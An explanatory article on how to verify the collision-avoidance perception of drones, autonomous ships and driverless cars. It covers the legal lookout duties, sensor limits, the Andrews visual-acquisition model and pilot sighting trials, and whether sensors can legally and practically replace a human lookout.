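# Verifying the environmental perception of autonomous systems that must yield or avoid

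## The duty to yield and what an autonomous system must perceive

An autonomous vehicle moves through shared space without a person steering it or watching it continuously. Examples include parcel drones flying beyond their operator's sight, ships with an empty bridge, driverless cars and warehouse robots. Each must avoid hitting people and other traffic, and give way where the rules give someone else priority. To do both, it relies on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor signals into an estimate of what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving. Verifying perception means establishing, with evidence that someone other than the maker can check, that this estimate is good enough for both tasks.

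In ordinary vehicles, a human watches continuously for other traffic and hazards, and a good deal of law governs this task. Sailors call it the lookout, and the word also fits pilots and drivers.

### Three duties

In aviation, the duty is called see and avoid. *Right-of-way rules*, section 91.113 of the aviation rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires everyone operating an aircraft, including pilots flying on instruments, to be vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft" whenever the weather permits. The section also specifies who must yield. When two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same height, the one on the other's right has priority. Two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right. Gliders have priority over powered aircraft, and balloons over all other categories of aircraft. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the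 other aircraft "unless well clear", but the rule doesn't specify a distance. Section 91.111, as printed in the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations, forbids flying "so close to another aircraft as to create a collision hazard", also without specifying a distance.

In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) say that the aircraft with priority should not have to manoeuvre at all. If it has to swerve, the other aircraft has broken the rule, even if they do not collide. They also point out that the duty does not depend on how often aircraft meet, so an operator cannot fulfil it by showing that the local sky is nearly empty. US law may soon shift some of the burden to crewed aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed giving drones presumptive priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast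 their position, with exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The duty is broader at sea. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the circumstances, so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The rule applies in any visibility, including fog. Under Rule 7, a vessel must treat a risk of collision as existing if there is any doubt, or if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel hardly changes, because two vessels closing on a steady bearing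 are on course to reach the same point at the same time. The U.S. Coast Guard explains in *Where can I get a copy of the Navigation Rules?* that the rules impose only responsibilities and grant no rights, although sailors speak loosely of right of way.

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the treaty behind many national traffic codes, sets out drivers' duty of attention in several articles. Drivers must minimise any activity other than driving. They must choose a speed that lets them stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. Giving way means not proceeding if that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. At a crossing without signals, drivers must approach slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians who are using it "or about to use" it, so the driver has to judge whether a person on the kerb intends to cross. The convention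 also requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A new Article 34 bis adapts this requirement to automated driving, and the United Nations records its acceptance in January 2022.

All three duties presuppose perception, because nobody can yield to what they have not noticed. Nor does failing to notice excuse anyone. In September 2015 a licensed captain delivering a 60-foot boat from Newport, Rhode Island, ran over a 23-foot fishing boat and killed the only person aboard. He testified that he had not seen it. According to BoatUS's *keeping a proper lookout*, the trial ended in a guilty verdict for, among other things, failing to keep a proper lookout. The same reasoning has an awkward consequence for machines. An uncrewed boat that passes safely behind a trawler without ever registering it has been lucky, and its clean record is no evidence of a lookout. (Human lookouts miss a lot as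 well, which bears on how high to set the bar.)

### From signal to manoeuvre

Engineers use the term "detect and avoid" for the drone's version of "see and avoid". *Detect and Avoid*, an account of NASA's work on bringing drones into shared airspace, describes how sensors replace the pilot's eyesight and a mathematical expression replaces the pilot's judgement of what counts as "well clear".

If a drone is flying at 25 metres per second and a light aircraft is coming straight at it at 50, the gap between them shrinks by 75 metres every second. At a distance of 1,500 metres, they have 20 seconds left before they collide. In the terms used in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the drone is the ownship and the aircraft is the intruder. Zeitlin, in *Progress on Requirements and Standards for Sense & Avoid*, divides what must happen in that time into eight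 functions: detect, track, evaluate, prioritise, declare a threat, determine a manoeuvre, command it and execute it. Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *AirTrack*, describe a working camera system that performs the early functions for small drones. They tested it on a Cessna and on a drone with a helicopter flying towards it.

Sensing comes first, and at long range it yields very little. In one AirTrack test image, 2,448 pixels wide, the intruder covered fewer than 15. For detection, the software lines up successive frames to cancel the camera's own motion, searches the whole image for likely objects, and then runs a second detector on small crops around the strongest candidates. It misses aircraft more often below the horizon, where they appear against ground clutter, than against open sky. Tracking then links the detections from frame to frame into one moving object. A further classifier,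 which Ghosh and colleagues trained largely on the system's own earlier mistakes, decides whether the object is an aircraft at all. (The detectors and the classifier are neural networks, programs that acquire their behaviour from examples, and these bring assurance problems of their own.)

Prediction asks how long is left. A single camera does not measure distance directly, but an approaching object grows in the image, and the rate of growth gives the time to closest approach. If the box around the intruder has area a₁ at time t₁ and area a₂ at time t₂, AirTrack computes

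time left = (t₂ − t₁) / (√(a₂/a₁) − 1)

Suppose the box grows from 10 by 10 pixels to 11 by 11 in one second. The ratio of the areas is 1.21, its square root is 1.1, and ten seconds remain. If the software draws the second box one pixel short on one side, at 11 by 10, the square root drops to about 1.05 and the estimate roughly doubles, to 20 seconds. Real systems therefore smooth their estimates over many frames, which adds some delay.

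The last two steps are decision and manoeuvre. The system has to judge whether the predicted paths call for action, choose a turn, climb or descent that follows the right-of-way rules, and get the aircraft to carry it out. Zeitlin stresses that the system must repeat the whole chain for as long as the intruder is in view, since the intruder may turn too.

| Step | Example of an error | What an onlooker sees |
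|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Glare washes out the pixels that contain the aircraft | The drone flies straight on |
| Detection | The software treats the speck as background | The drone flies straight on |
| Tracking | The software joins the aircraft's path to a bird's | The drone turns late, or one way and then the other |
| Classification | The software rejects the aircraft as a bird, or accepts a bird as an aircraft | The drone flies straight on, or swerves in an empty sky |
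| Prediction | The estimate is 20 seconds when 10 remain | The drone turns late |
| Decision | The software picks a left turn in a head-on meeting | The drone turns into the path of an aircraft that is correctly turning right |
| Manoeuvre | The command arrives late, or the drone turns sluggishly | The drone turns late or too little |

Entries in the right-hand column repeat, so someone watching from the ground cannot tell glare from a bad classifier, and often cannot tell either from a slow radio link. Errors also combine. Zeitlin notes that a late or inaccurate detection makes a collision more likely but not certain, and that a small measurement error, a slow decision and a delayed link may together cause a collision that none would cause alone. To find out which step failed, an investigator needs a record of what passed between the steps.

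Ghosh and colleagues report that AirTrack held a track on the intruder with a probability above 95% out to 700 metres. At the closing speed in this example, 700 metres leaves a little over nine seconds for everything after tracking.

### The sensors and their weak points

Cameras are cheap and lightweight, and they record more detail than any other sensor. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list glare, bad weather, sudden changes in lighting and the inability to measure depth directly among the weaknesses of cameras. Lidar produces an accurate three-dimensional picture by sending out laser light and timing the reflections, though some types compare frequencies instead. Fog and rain scatter the light, and some surfaces absorb it.

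Radar does the same job with radio waves, measures speed as well as distance, and works in the dark. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates it high in both rain and fog. It rates cameras poor in both, and lidar medium in rain and poor in fog. But radar's resolution is coarse, so it is worse at identifying objects. Its signals can also bounce off several surfaces on the way back and produce ghost targets, and other radars can interfere with it. The sea rules have long accounted for radar's limits. Rule 6 requires ships with radar to consider that it may not detect small vessels and ice in time, and Rule 7 warns against assumptions based on "scanty radar information". On small drones, the problem is often that radar weighs too much or draws too much power.

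Acoustic sensors, which are microphones with software that recognises engines or propellers, can pick up an aircraft from any direction, even behind cloud. But they must detect it over the wind and the motors of the aircraft carrying them. Sound also takes about three seconds to arrive from an aircraft a kilometre away, and by then an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second has moved about 150 metres.

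The fifth source, Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), depends on the other aircraft's cooperation. That aircraft works out its position by satellite navigation and transmits it at regular intervals, so any receiver in range gets an identity and a position without image processing. If the satellite fix is wrong, the broadcast position is wrong too. Katz and colleagues note that collision avoidance systems must check ADS-B data by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically, before relying on it. Gliders and ultralights may carry no such equipment, so a lack of broadcasts does not mean that the sky is empty. The drone must find this non-cooperative traffic by radar, camera or sound, and it is the reason that perception is hard to verify in aviation.

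Few of these weaknesses are faults in the strict sense. Possenti and colleagues distinguish a fault, which is an abnormal condition such as a dead pixel or a failing laser, from a limit on what a working sensor can do. Car makers have one safety standard for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and another for insufficient performance (ISO 21448). A camera pointed at the sun falls under the second, and making the hardware more reliable will not fix the problem. Designers therefore combine sensors that fail in different conditions. This helps, but Possenti and colleagues note that the combination can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one it is.

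### The vocabulary of testing

A detector can make two kinds of error: a missed detection, when it fails to report an object that is there, and a false alarm, when it reports one that is not. Setting it to report fainter specks reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, because it will pick up more birds as well as more aircraft. False alarms also affect safety, because pilots who receive many needless alerts come to distrust the system, and an unnecessary swerve can itself create a hazard.

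Counting either kind of error requires ground truth, a record of what was present, obtained independently of the system under test. A satellite-navigation log from the intruder is a good example. A list of aircraft that people found in the drone's own footage is weaker, because an aircraft hidden by glare will be missing from the list too, and the miss won't be counted.

An error rate also means little without the conditions it applies to. The operational design domain states these conditions by listing the places, weather, light, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to work. Ghosh and colleagues trained and evaluated AirTrack on an image collection in which 69% of sequences had good visibility and 5% had poor visibility. An average error rate over such a collection mostly reflects performance on clear days, so it would be of little use to an operator who wants to fly in haze.

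Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that the specification suits the real task. Two requirements in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), a worked example for aviation's main software standard, show how much the two can differ. The first is that the system shall detect cooperative traffic at 20 nautical miles or more. A test team can verify this with a transponder and enough clear airspace, but a system could pass while never detecting a glider that lacks one. The second, that the system shall determine a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, has the right aim, but nobody can verify it until someone specifies which encounters count and how often the manoeuvre must succeed. Certification is the formal step in which an authority accepts the results of both verification and validation and permits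 the system's use.

### What makes a check independent

Makers are right to test their own products, but whether an outsider should trust the results depends on who chose the tests, who held the ground-truth data and who computed the scores.

The choice of tests matters because perception fails more often in some conditions than in others. A maker who knows that a detector struggles below the horizon can, without being dishonest, schedule only flights in which the intruder appears against the sky. Control of the truth data matters because developers who can see the answers will tune to them, and the score will measure how well the system fits that test. Outsiders supplied the truth data for AirTrack, whose labelled images came from a public competition run with Amazon's drone division. But AirTrack's developers set aside a tenth of the collection for evaluation, chose the measures and computed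 the results. That is ordinary research practice and the results may well be right, but an authority could not treat them as an independent check.

The computation involves a good deal of discretion, though it looks like clerical work. Someone has to decide how close a reported position must be to the true one, whether an intermittent track counts as held, and which flights to discard as invalid. They must also decide whether to credit a detection at 300 metres, which comes four seconds before impact in the head-on meeting above.

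## How well people keep a lookout

Any claim that a machine keeps a lookout as well as a person requires a measurement of how well people do it. Aviation researchers have measured this by flying a second aircraft, without warning, past pilots in ordinary light aircraft and recording whether and when the pilots noticed it. In the two largest mixed sets of encounters, the pilots missed it about half the time. BASI, then Australia's air safety investigator, reviewed the research on pilots who get no warning of traffic and called see and avoid "far from reliable", though it accepted that the principle prevents many collisions.

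### A formula for spotting an aircraft

A raw count of sightings is hard to apply elsewhere. Pilots who miss half of the small aircraft approaching them at 250 knots might miss few airliners, and fewer still if the airliners were slow. Andrews (1989), in *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, describes a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed to carry results from one situation to another. It treats a sighting as a chance event with a rate, much as physicists treat radioactive decay. A rate of 0.02 per second means roughly a 2% chance of seeing the other aircraft in the next second. The rate is

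sighting rate = β × (A / r²) × exp(−2.996 r / R)

A is the area that the other aircraft presents to the pilot and r is its distance, so A/r² is its apparent size. At half the distance, it looks four times as large. The exponential term accounts for haze. R is the visibility, defined as the distance at which a target keeps only 5% of its contrast with the background, and the constant is 2.996 because exp(−2.996) is 0.05. β is the search effectiveness, which covers everything about the pilot, including how often they look out, where they look, and how readily they notice what is there. Researchers can't calculate β from first principles, so they fit it to flights in which pilots did or did not see something.

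Underhill and colleagues used a wireframe model to calculate that a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, has a visible area of 110 square feet from the front and 430 from directly above. When one is coming head-on at a distance of one nautical mile (6,076 feet), A/r² is about 3 millionths of a steradian, the unit of solid angle. If visibility is five nautical miles, haze reduces the effect to 55% of that. With β at 17,000, the value Andrews fitted, the sighting rate is 0.028 per second, so a pilot would take 36 seconds on average to see the Cessna if it stayed at that distance. With β at 2,859, which researchers in Mississippi fitted in 2024, the rate is about 0.005 per second and the average wait is 214 seconds.

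Two Cessnas flying towards each other at 100 knots each cover the last mile between them in 18 seconds. To find the chance of a sighting by a given moment, Andrews adds up apparent size times the haze factor over the approach to that point, and calls the sum the opportunity integral, Q. The probability of a sighting is then 1 − exp(−βQ). For this pair of aircraft, the chance that one pilot has seen the other with 12 seconds left is about 41% at the older β and 9% at the newer one.

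A pilot who sights another aircraft less than about twelve seconds before a collision has seen it too late to avoid it. *Validation of Low-Altitude Detect and Avoid Standards* (2023), by ASSURE, an FAA-funded university research consortium, repeats the usual estimate. A pilot needs about a second to recognise the object as an aircraft, five to realise that it is on a collision course and four to choose a turn. Moving the controls and waiting for the aircraft to respond take most of the remaining two and a half. The researchers think the nine seconds for realising and choosing are on the cautious side.

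### Where 17,000 comes from

The older value comes from a flight test of 24 pilots, reported in *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991). The laboratory recruited them in 1986 with notices at Massachusetts and New Hampshire airfields advertising a study of workload. Each pilot flew a Beech Bonanza on a triangular route of about 45 minutes, with a safety pilot in the other seat. Three times during the flight, a twin-engined Cessna 421 passed close by with 500 feet of vertical separation. The safety pilot asked questions, such as where Worcester Airport was, so that looking for traffic would seem like one task among several. Only two pilots realized that the Cessna was part of the test, and neither did so before the third pass.

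The pilots saw the other aircraft in 36 of 64 encounters, at a median distance of 0.99 nautical miles. Most of these encounters had closing speeds of around 250 knots. At that speed, the median distance leaves about 14 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

The pilots differed widely. Andrews estimated β for each pilot by dividing their sightings by the total opportunity they had. By this method, the last pilot tested, who saw the Cessna early both times, scores about 73,000, while two others who missed it on all three passes score zero. Andrews points out that much of this difference is luck, since nobody had more than three chances. Pilots qualified to fly on instruments tended to do better, and older pilots worse. The safety pilots' estimates of how much of the time each pilot spent looking outside ranged from 35% to 90% and had almost no correlation with β. Andrews suspected that only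 part of that time went into a productive search.

Knowing where to look helped far more. In earlier flights with a cockpit display that showed the position of nearby traffic, pilots saw the other aircraft in 57 of 66 encounters. The fitted β was 140,000, so one second of searching with the display was as effective as about eight seconds without it.

In an early use of the model, Andrews analyzed the collision of a small Piper and an Aeromexico DC-9 over Cerritos, California, which killed 82 people on 31 August 1986. Neither crew had received a warning about the other aircraft, and witnesses saw no attempt to avoid the collision. Andrews calculated that the airliner's two pilots, if both were searching, had a 42% chance of seeing the Piper at least 12 seconds before impact. The Piper's pilot, with a target eight times larger, had a 90% chance of seeing the DC-9 in time. But investigators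 found that he had mistaken one freeway for another and strayed off course, so he was probably looking to his left for Disneyland, a landmark local pilots used, while the DC-9 approached from 50 degrees to his right.

That case shows why some researchers think 17,000 overstates how well pilots keep a lookout. According to Underhill and colleagues, Clothier and co-workers concluded in 2017 that the conditions of the test flights probably made the model too optimistic. Santel, who reconstructed a mid-air collision with flight crews in a simulator, similarly concluded in 2023 that the crews in the accident may have been paying notably less attention than Andrews's volunteers. Underhill and colleagues agree with both. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pilot with an observer in the next seat is less likely to daydream. Andrews acknowledged this, but thought that flying an unfamiliar aircraft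 had probably made some of the volunteers perform worse.

Andrews also fitted β only to the part of the sky where pilots normally search, from ten o'clock to two o'clock and within 10 degrees of the horizon, and warned that this β would probably be too high for aircraft approaching from elsewhere. Anyone who applies 17,000 to the whole view from a cockpit assumes that pilots search the edges as thoroughly as the middle.

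### The Mississippi trials

Mississippi State University has since run two much larger sets of flights for the FAA, called A23 and A65. Together they involved 137 pilots, most of them flight students at Delta State University in Cleveland, Mississippi. As in 1986, the pilots did not know what the test was about until afterwards. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) describes the second project, in which the pilots also wore eye-tracking glasses. The glasses recorded where they were looking and helped the researchers verify when each sighting occurred.

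| Flights | Other aircraft and geometry | Seen | Share | Typical distance when seen (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1986 | Twin-engined aircraft, intercepts | 36 of 64 | 56% | 0.99 (median) |
| Mississippi, A23 | Light aircraft, mostly head-on or crossing | 143 of 298 | 48% | 1.04 |
| Mississippi, A65 | Light aircraft, overtaken | 55 of 60 | 92% | 1.35 |
| Mississippi, A65 | Helicopter, overtaken | 15 of 33 | 45% | 0.77 |
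| Mississippi, A65 | Helicopter, head-on | 6 of 24 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Mississippi, A65 | Helicopter, crossing from the left | 8 of 11 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Mississippi, A65 | Helicopter, crossing from the right | 4 of 11 | 36% | 1.02 |
| Mississippi, A65 | Drone, overtaken | 22 of 50 | 44% | 0.34 |

(Distances in the Mississippi rows are averages over the aircraft that pilots saw.)

ASSURE reports that 43% of all encounters in A65 led to a sighting, but its counts give 110 of 189, or 58%. The 43% matches the helicopter and drone encounters alone (55 of 129). Neither figure is much use as a general detection rate, because a different mix of flights could have raised or lowered it.

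The overtakes of light aircraft were the easy cases. The gap closed at an average of only 43 knots, so a pilot who saw the other aircraft at 1.35 nautical miles had nearly two minutes to act. Pilots missed three-quarters of the head-on helicopters, and the rest were on average 0.45 nautical miles away when seen, closing at about 110 knots. That left just under 15 seconds, barely enough for the 12.5 seconds needed to react and turn. Some sightings counted as "seen" in the table may therefore have come too late to help.

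The drone was a 60% scale model of a Piper Cub with an 18-foot wingspan, much bigger than a delivery drone. Pilots still failed to see it more than half the times they overtook it.

Pilots spotted 8 of the 11 helicopters that crossed from the left but only 4 of the 11 that crossed from the right, perhaps because they sit on the left of their own aircraft and see less to their right. The aircraft on the right has priority, so pilots may be more likely to miss the aircraft they must give way to. Eleven encounters on each side are too few to be sure, though. A23 had 86 crossings from the left and 84 from the right, and its average sighting distances differed little (1.22 and 1.14 nautical miles).

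The eye trackers showed that less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow range of angles, while pilots with more hours scanned more of the view. The 41 pilots who said they had paid more attention to traffic than usual were no more likely to see it than those who said they had behaved normally, so a pilot's report of keeping a careful lookout is poor evidence of one.

### Why the newer β is so much lower

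The fitted value of β depends heavily on the region of sky that the model assumes the pilot was searching, so the data don't support the conclusion that today's students search six times less effectively than the pilots of 1986. ASSURE fitted the A23 encounters several times, changing only that region. β was 17,988 with Andrews's narrow window, almost the same as his value. It was 8,563 with the wider field of view that Underhill and colleagues use, and 5,819 with no limits. A wider window adds more time during which the pilot could in principle have seen the other aircraft, but few extra sightings, so the fitted effectiveness falls. Another version let β decline gradually towards the edges of the view, and gave 7,438 for straight ahead.

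So about half of the drop comes from redrawing the window. A second halving, from a β of 8,563 to 4,081, is harder to explain. A65 reanalyzed the A23 flights using nearly the same wide window and listed the same 298 encounters and 118 usable sightings, so the difference must come from the analysis and not from the pilots. Pooling those flights with the light-aircraft overtakes and the helicopters then brought β down to 2,859. Both reports also print the probability of a sighting as exp(−βQ), presumably a slip for 1 − exp(−βQ), since the printed formula would make an invisible aircraft certain to be seen.

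The separate fits show that β measures how well pilots search, not what share of intruders they see. The light-aircraft overtakes had the lowest β, 1,831, yet pilots saw 92% of the intruders because they had so long to look that even a poor search would usually succeed. The helicopter flights had a higher β, 2,592, but far fewer sightings, because the pilots had less opportunity to see the intruders.

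These values are also uncertain, with standard deviations of 1,048 for the overtakes and 1,536 for the refitted A23 flights. ASSURE recommends the pooled value of 2,859, give or take 486, and says it cannot tell whether the differences come from the type of encounter or from using different pilots in each project. The fit for the drone is even weaker. The method excludes sightings closer than 0.3 nautical miles, where the formula may not hold, which removed 11 of the 22 sightings.

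For a pilot searching the whole view from a cockpit, a β in the low thousands is probably a better guess than 17,000. The case is less clear for an aircraft dead ahead, since students and volunteers performed alike in the forward window. The choice matters because regulators use simulations built on β to judge how much collision risk two human pilots remove, and a lower β makes human performance easier for an autonomous system to match.

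### What the flights leave out

All the Mississippi pilots came from one school and flew over the same flat farmland. Their average age in A65 was under 22. The planned encounters took place in cruise flight, when pilots have less to do than near an airport, and the researchers assumed a visibility of 10 nautical miles throughout.

For safety, the test aircraft stayed 500 feet apart vertically, so no pilot ever faced a true collision course. The trials may therefore undercount late sightings. An aircraft 500 feet below is only about 5 degrees under the horizon at one nautical mile, but 15 degrees under it at 0.3 miles, close to where the nose cuts off the view. On a real collision course it would stay in the windscreen and keep growing. The trials may also make early sightings too easy, because an aircraft that is going to miss drifts across the view, and several pilots said that movement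 caught their eye. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves against the background. There is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger without flying real collision courses, which the safety rules exist to prevent.

Repetition also helped the pilots. The same helicopter could pass up to eight times in one flight, and some pilots said they began to watch for it and predict where it would appear next.

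Underhill and colleagues found in their simulations that visibility, which they varied from 2 to 5 nautical miles, affected the result more than β did. Pilots in Mississippi also complained about haze. But Andrews noticed that exceptionally clear days could also be bad, because they lack the bright band that a little haze puts along the horizon, against which an aircraft stands out. On one such day, the test team had to abandon all three intercepts because the Cessna's crew could not see the Bonanza by the time it was two nautical miles away, even though they were looking for it and had a traffic display to help them. The formula doesn't include this effect, so in it clearer air always makes aircraft easier to see.

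### Ships and cars

None of these values of β applies to people keeping watch on a ship's bridge or driving a car. Apparent size and contrast matter in any visual search, but Andrews cautioned that the model holds only where people search about as well as they did in the flights it is based on, and sailors and drivers have different tasks.

The main difference at sea is that lookouts have more time. Two ships three nautical miles apart, closing at a combined 20 knots, have nine minutes before they meet, so a half-minute lapse that could kill a pilot matters little. The hard part is keeping watch for hours and recognising that a light on a steady bearing means danger. A useful benchmark for a ship's lookout would therefore cover whole watches, including dull and night watches, and count the vessels that the lookout noticed early enough for the ship to give way.

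A driver at 50 kilometres per hour reaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in about two seconds. The pedestrian is usually in plain view, but the driver must be looking there and realise that the person is about to step out. To measure this, researchers time the driver's response from the moment the danger became apparent, and they must judge when that was. The 56% figure for pilots and a driver's reaction time measure different abilities and can't be put on a common scale.

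Even within aviation, "as good as a human pilot" is too vague to be a specification. Someone writing a requirement could take either 92% or 25% from the A65 flights, and both figures would describe pilots from the same school. The requirement has to state the other aircraft's size, direction and speed, the weather, and how many seconds must remain when the system sees the aircraft. Otherwise, a manufacturer could meet the requirement by choosing the encounters in which people do worst.

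## What it means for sensors to replace a human lookout

Even with the intruder's size, the weather and the seconds remaining specified, the standard for matching a human lookout still has to be defined. People use "equivalent" to mean that the system does the same job as a lookout, that it has no more collisions than a human would, or that it performs as well as a hypothetical human who is competent and always attentive. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

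### Equivalent in what sense

A crewless cargo ship with good radar and cameras but no microphones can't hear a small wooden fishing boat sounding its horn ahead in fog. Under Rule 19 of the collision regulations, a vessel that hears a fog signal apparently forward of its beam must slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision. The horn therefore doesn't trigger this requirement for the cargo ship. The ship lacks task equivalence because it doesn't listen, as a human lookout does.

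An autonomous ship that cannot detect sound may still find most fishing boats by radar several miles away, long before anyone could hear a horn. If a fleet of such ships had no more collisions than crewed ships on the same routes, it would have outcome equivalence.

An idealised lookout would hear every horn and also watch the radar. The ship fails to meet that standard whenever its radar misses a boat whose horn the lookout would have heard. But the idealised lookout still has human reflexes, so a collision that a competent person could not have prevented does not count as a failure, even if a machine could have prevented it.

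The difficulty of the test depends on which meaning is used. A drone that missed four in ten light aircraft would do better than the pilots in the larger Mississippi trial, who missed about half, but would fall far short of a hypothetical pilot who misses none.

Task equivalence matters because some of a human lookout's tasks supply information that is hard to get any other way. At night, a vessel that has lost the ability to manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, and other ships must keep clear of it. Radar gives its position and speed but not its condition. A ship can't make up for missing the lights by keeping away from everything, because Rule 17 requires a vessel with priority to hold its course and speed, at least at first. The ship therefore has to know what kind of vessel it has met to decide whether to turn or hold its course.

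### The argument for substitution

The case for letting sensors replace a human lookout is an argument from outcome equivalence. It holds that the lookout duty exists to prevent collisions, that this result can be measured, and that the sensors achieve it, so a vehicle with those sensors meets the duty. The argument is good within limits, but every step needs some correction.

The rules require a lookout in order to prevent collisions, but a lookout also serves other purposes. A sailor on watch may notice a flare or a person in the water, and the law of the sea obliges states to require their ships' masters to help people in danger. A ship can avoid every collision and still sail past a capsized dinghy. Other traffic also benefits from being noticed, since an aircraft with right of way should not have to swerve. When a human lookout fails, someone can be held responsible, as the captain was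 in the Rhode Island case.

A defender of substitution can accept all this and propose testing for more results. Testers can count forced swerves as well as collisions, and they can put a dummy in the water to check whether the system detects a person. Responsibility is harder to treat as a result, but the law can assign it to an operator or a remote master. The purpose of the duty therefore supports substitution only if the tests cover everything the lookout was for, which counting collisions alone does not do.

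Measuring the result is also difficult, because both parties' actions affect whether they collide. A drone that detects nothing will still have no collisions if every pilot it meets turns away. A fair measurement has to separate what the machine did from what the other party did, for instance by using encounters in which the other aircraft doesn't react.

An average miss rate can also hide conditions in which a machine does worse than a human lookout. Suppose human lookouts miss 10% of approaching aircraft in ordinary light and 20% when looking into a low sun, while a machine misses 2% and 60% in the same conditions. If one encounter in twenty involves low sun, the humans miss 10.5% overall and the machine 4.9%, less than half as many. On a westbound evening delivery route where half the encounters involve low sun, the humans would miss 15% and the machine 31%.

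The usual remedy is to set a separate performance requirement for each condition, or to keep the system out of conditions it can't handle. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, takes the second approach in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). Under the code, each autonomous function should have a stated operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in), and the system should be able to detect whether it is still within that domain. A ship that leaves its permitted operating conditions altogether should enter a predefined fallback state.

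This works for conditions that someone thought to list. Low sun is easy to anticipate, and software can detect a washed-out camera image, but a detector that performs badly over one kind of ploughed field gives no such warning. Each added condition also needs its own evidence, and rare conditions provide few encounters to learn from. One possible objection is that a lower average risk saves lives, and that insisting on "no worse anywhere" would lose them. That argument is serious where the same people share the gains and the risks, but weaker for a pilot who always flies home at dusk and gets mostly the risks.

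Sceptics dispute the claim that sensors achieve the same result as a human lookout, because people also predict what others will do. A driver who sees a child look up from a phone and step back from the kerb expects the child to wait, and drives on. A sailor who sees men hauling a net guesses that their boat won't move.

A machine can partly make up for poor guesses about intent by leaving more room. Sailors must already assume a risk of collision when in doubt, and they can check for a steady bearing without knowing the other crew's plans. With miles of open water or air, extra caution causes little disruption. A car in a city has much less room. If it braked for every person near a kerb, it would hardly move and would surprise the drivers behind it. The objection is therefore strongest on roads and weaker at sea and in the air, where the machine mostly needs to know the other craft's position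 and motion.

People can also recognise things nobody prepared them for, such as a parachutist or a drifting container. A detector trained to find aircraft may discard both. Designers can reduce this problem by having radar or lidar treat any solid object as an obstacle, even if the software can't identify it, but the vehicle will then react to more birds and spray. Human lookouts aren't a reliable safeguard either, because they miss many ordinary aircraft.

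The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Use of electronic navigational aids* describes accidents caused mainly by over-reliance on electronic aids in place of a proper visual lookout. These accidents suggest that a system without a human lookout should have another way to cross-check its sensors. They don't show how much a well-designed combination of sensors would miss, because the crews involved had failed to cross-check.

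Another objection is that drones running the same software may fail in the same place for the same reason, whereas two pilots who each miss one aircraft in a thousand will rarely both miss the same one. The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) points to an accident on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, where two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 pounds, hit the same crane boom within minutes of each other. AOPA declined to speculate about the cause but thought the repetition indicated a systemic problem. If two drones each failed independently at a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of both failing would be one in a million, but if they share the cause, the second is almost certain to fail once the first has.

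A single accident can't establish how common this is, and its cause may have been outside perception, for example in the route planning. Human errors cluster too, since haze makes it harder for every pilot to see. Makers can also correct a shared fault across a whole fleet at once, whereas what one pilot learns from a mistake mostly stays with that pilot. But this advantage only applies after someone has noticed the first failure and stopped the other vehicles, and in Tolleson there were only minutes to do that.

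Sensors that pass all of these tests may still not meet the legal duty, because a rule can prescribe the means as well as the end. The collision regulations require a look-out "by sight and hearing". They let governments accept the closest possible compliance from vessels of special construction, but only for lights, shapes and sound-signalling equipment. Someone with authority therefore has to interpret whether a camera has "sight". Aviation, maritime and road regulators have so far done this in different ways.

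### Drones and the right of way

Ordinary commercial drones in the United States must currently yield to every other aircraft, and their operators must keep them in sight. To fly a drone beyond sight, an operator needs a waiver and has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid traffic. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025. Most relied on receiving ADS-B broadcasts, but the FAA had also accepted cameras, microphones and radar.

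The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the agency's proposed Part 108, which would replace case-by-case waivers with general rules and change who has to yield. A drone would have presumptive priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. It would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device, and to aircraft taking off or landing at any airport or heliport. It would also have to yield in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the larger airports, and over Category 5 areas, the most densely populated. A separate provision specifies where the drone must be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast.

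| Crewed aircraft | Who yields | Must the drone be able to detect it without a broadcast? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Drone | Not applicable |
| Silent, in Class B or C airspace | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Silent, taking off or landing elsewhere | Drone | No |
| Silent, anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | No |

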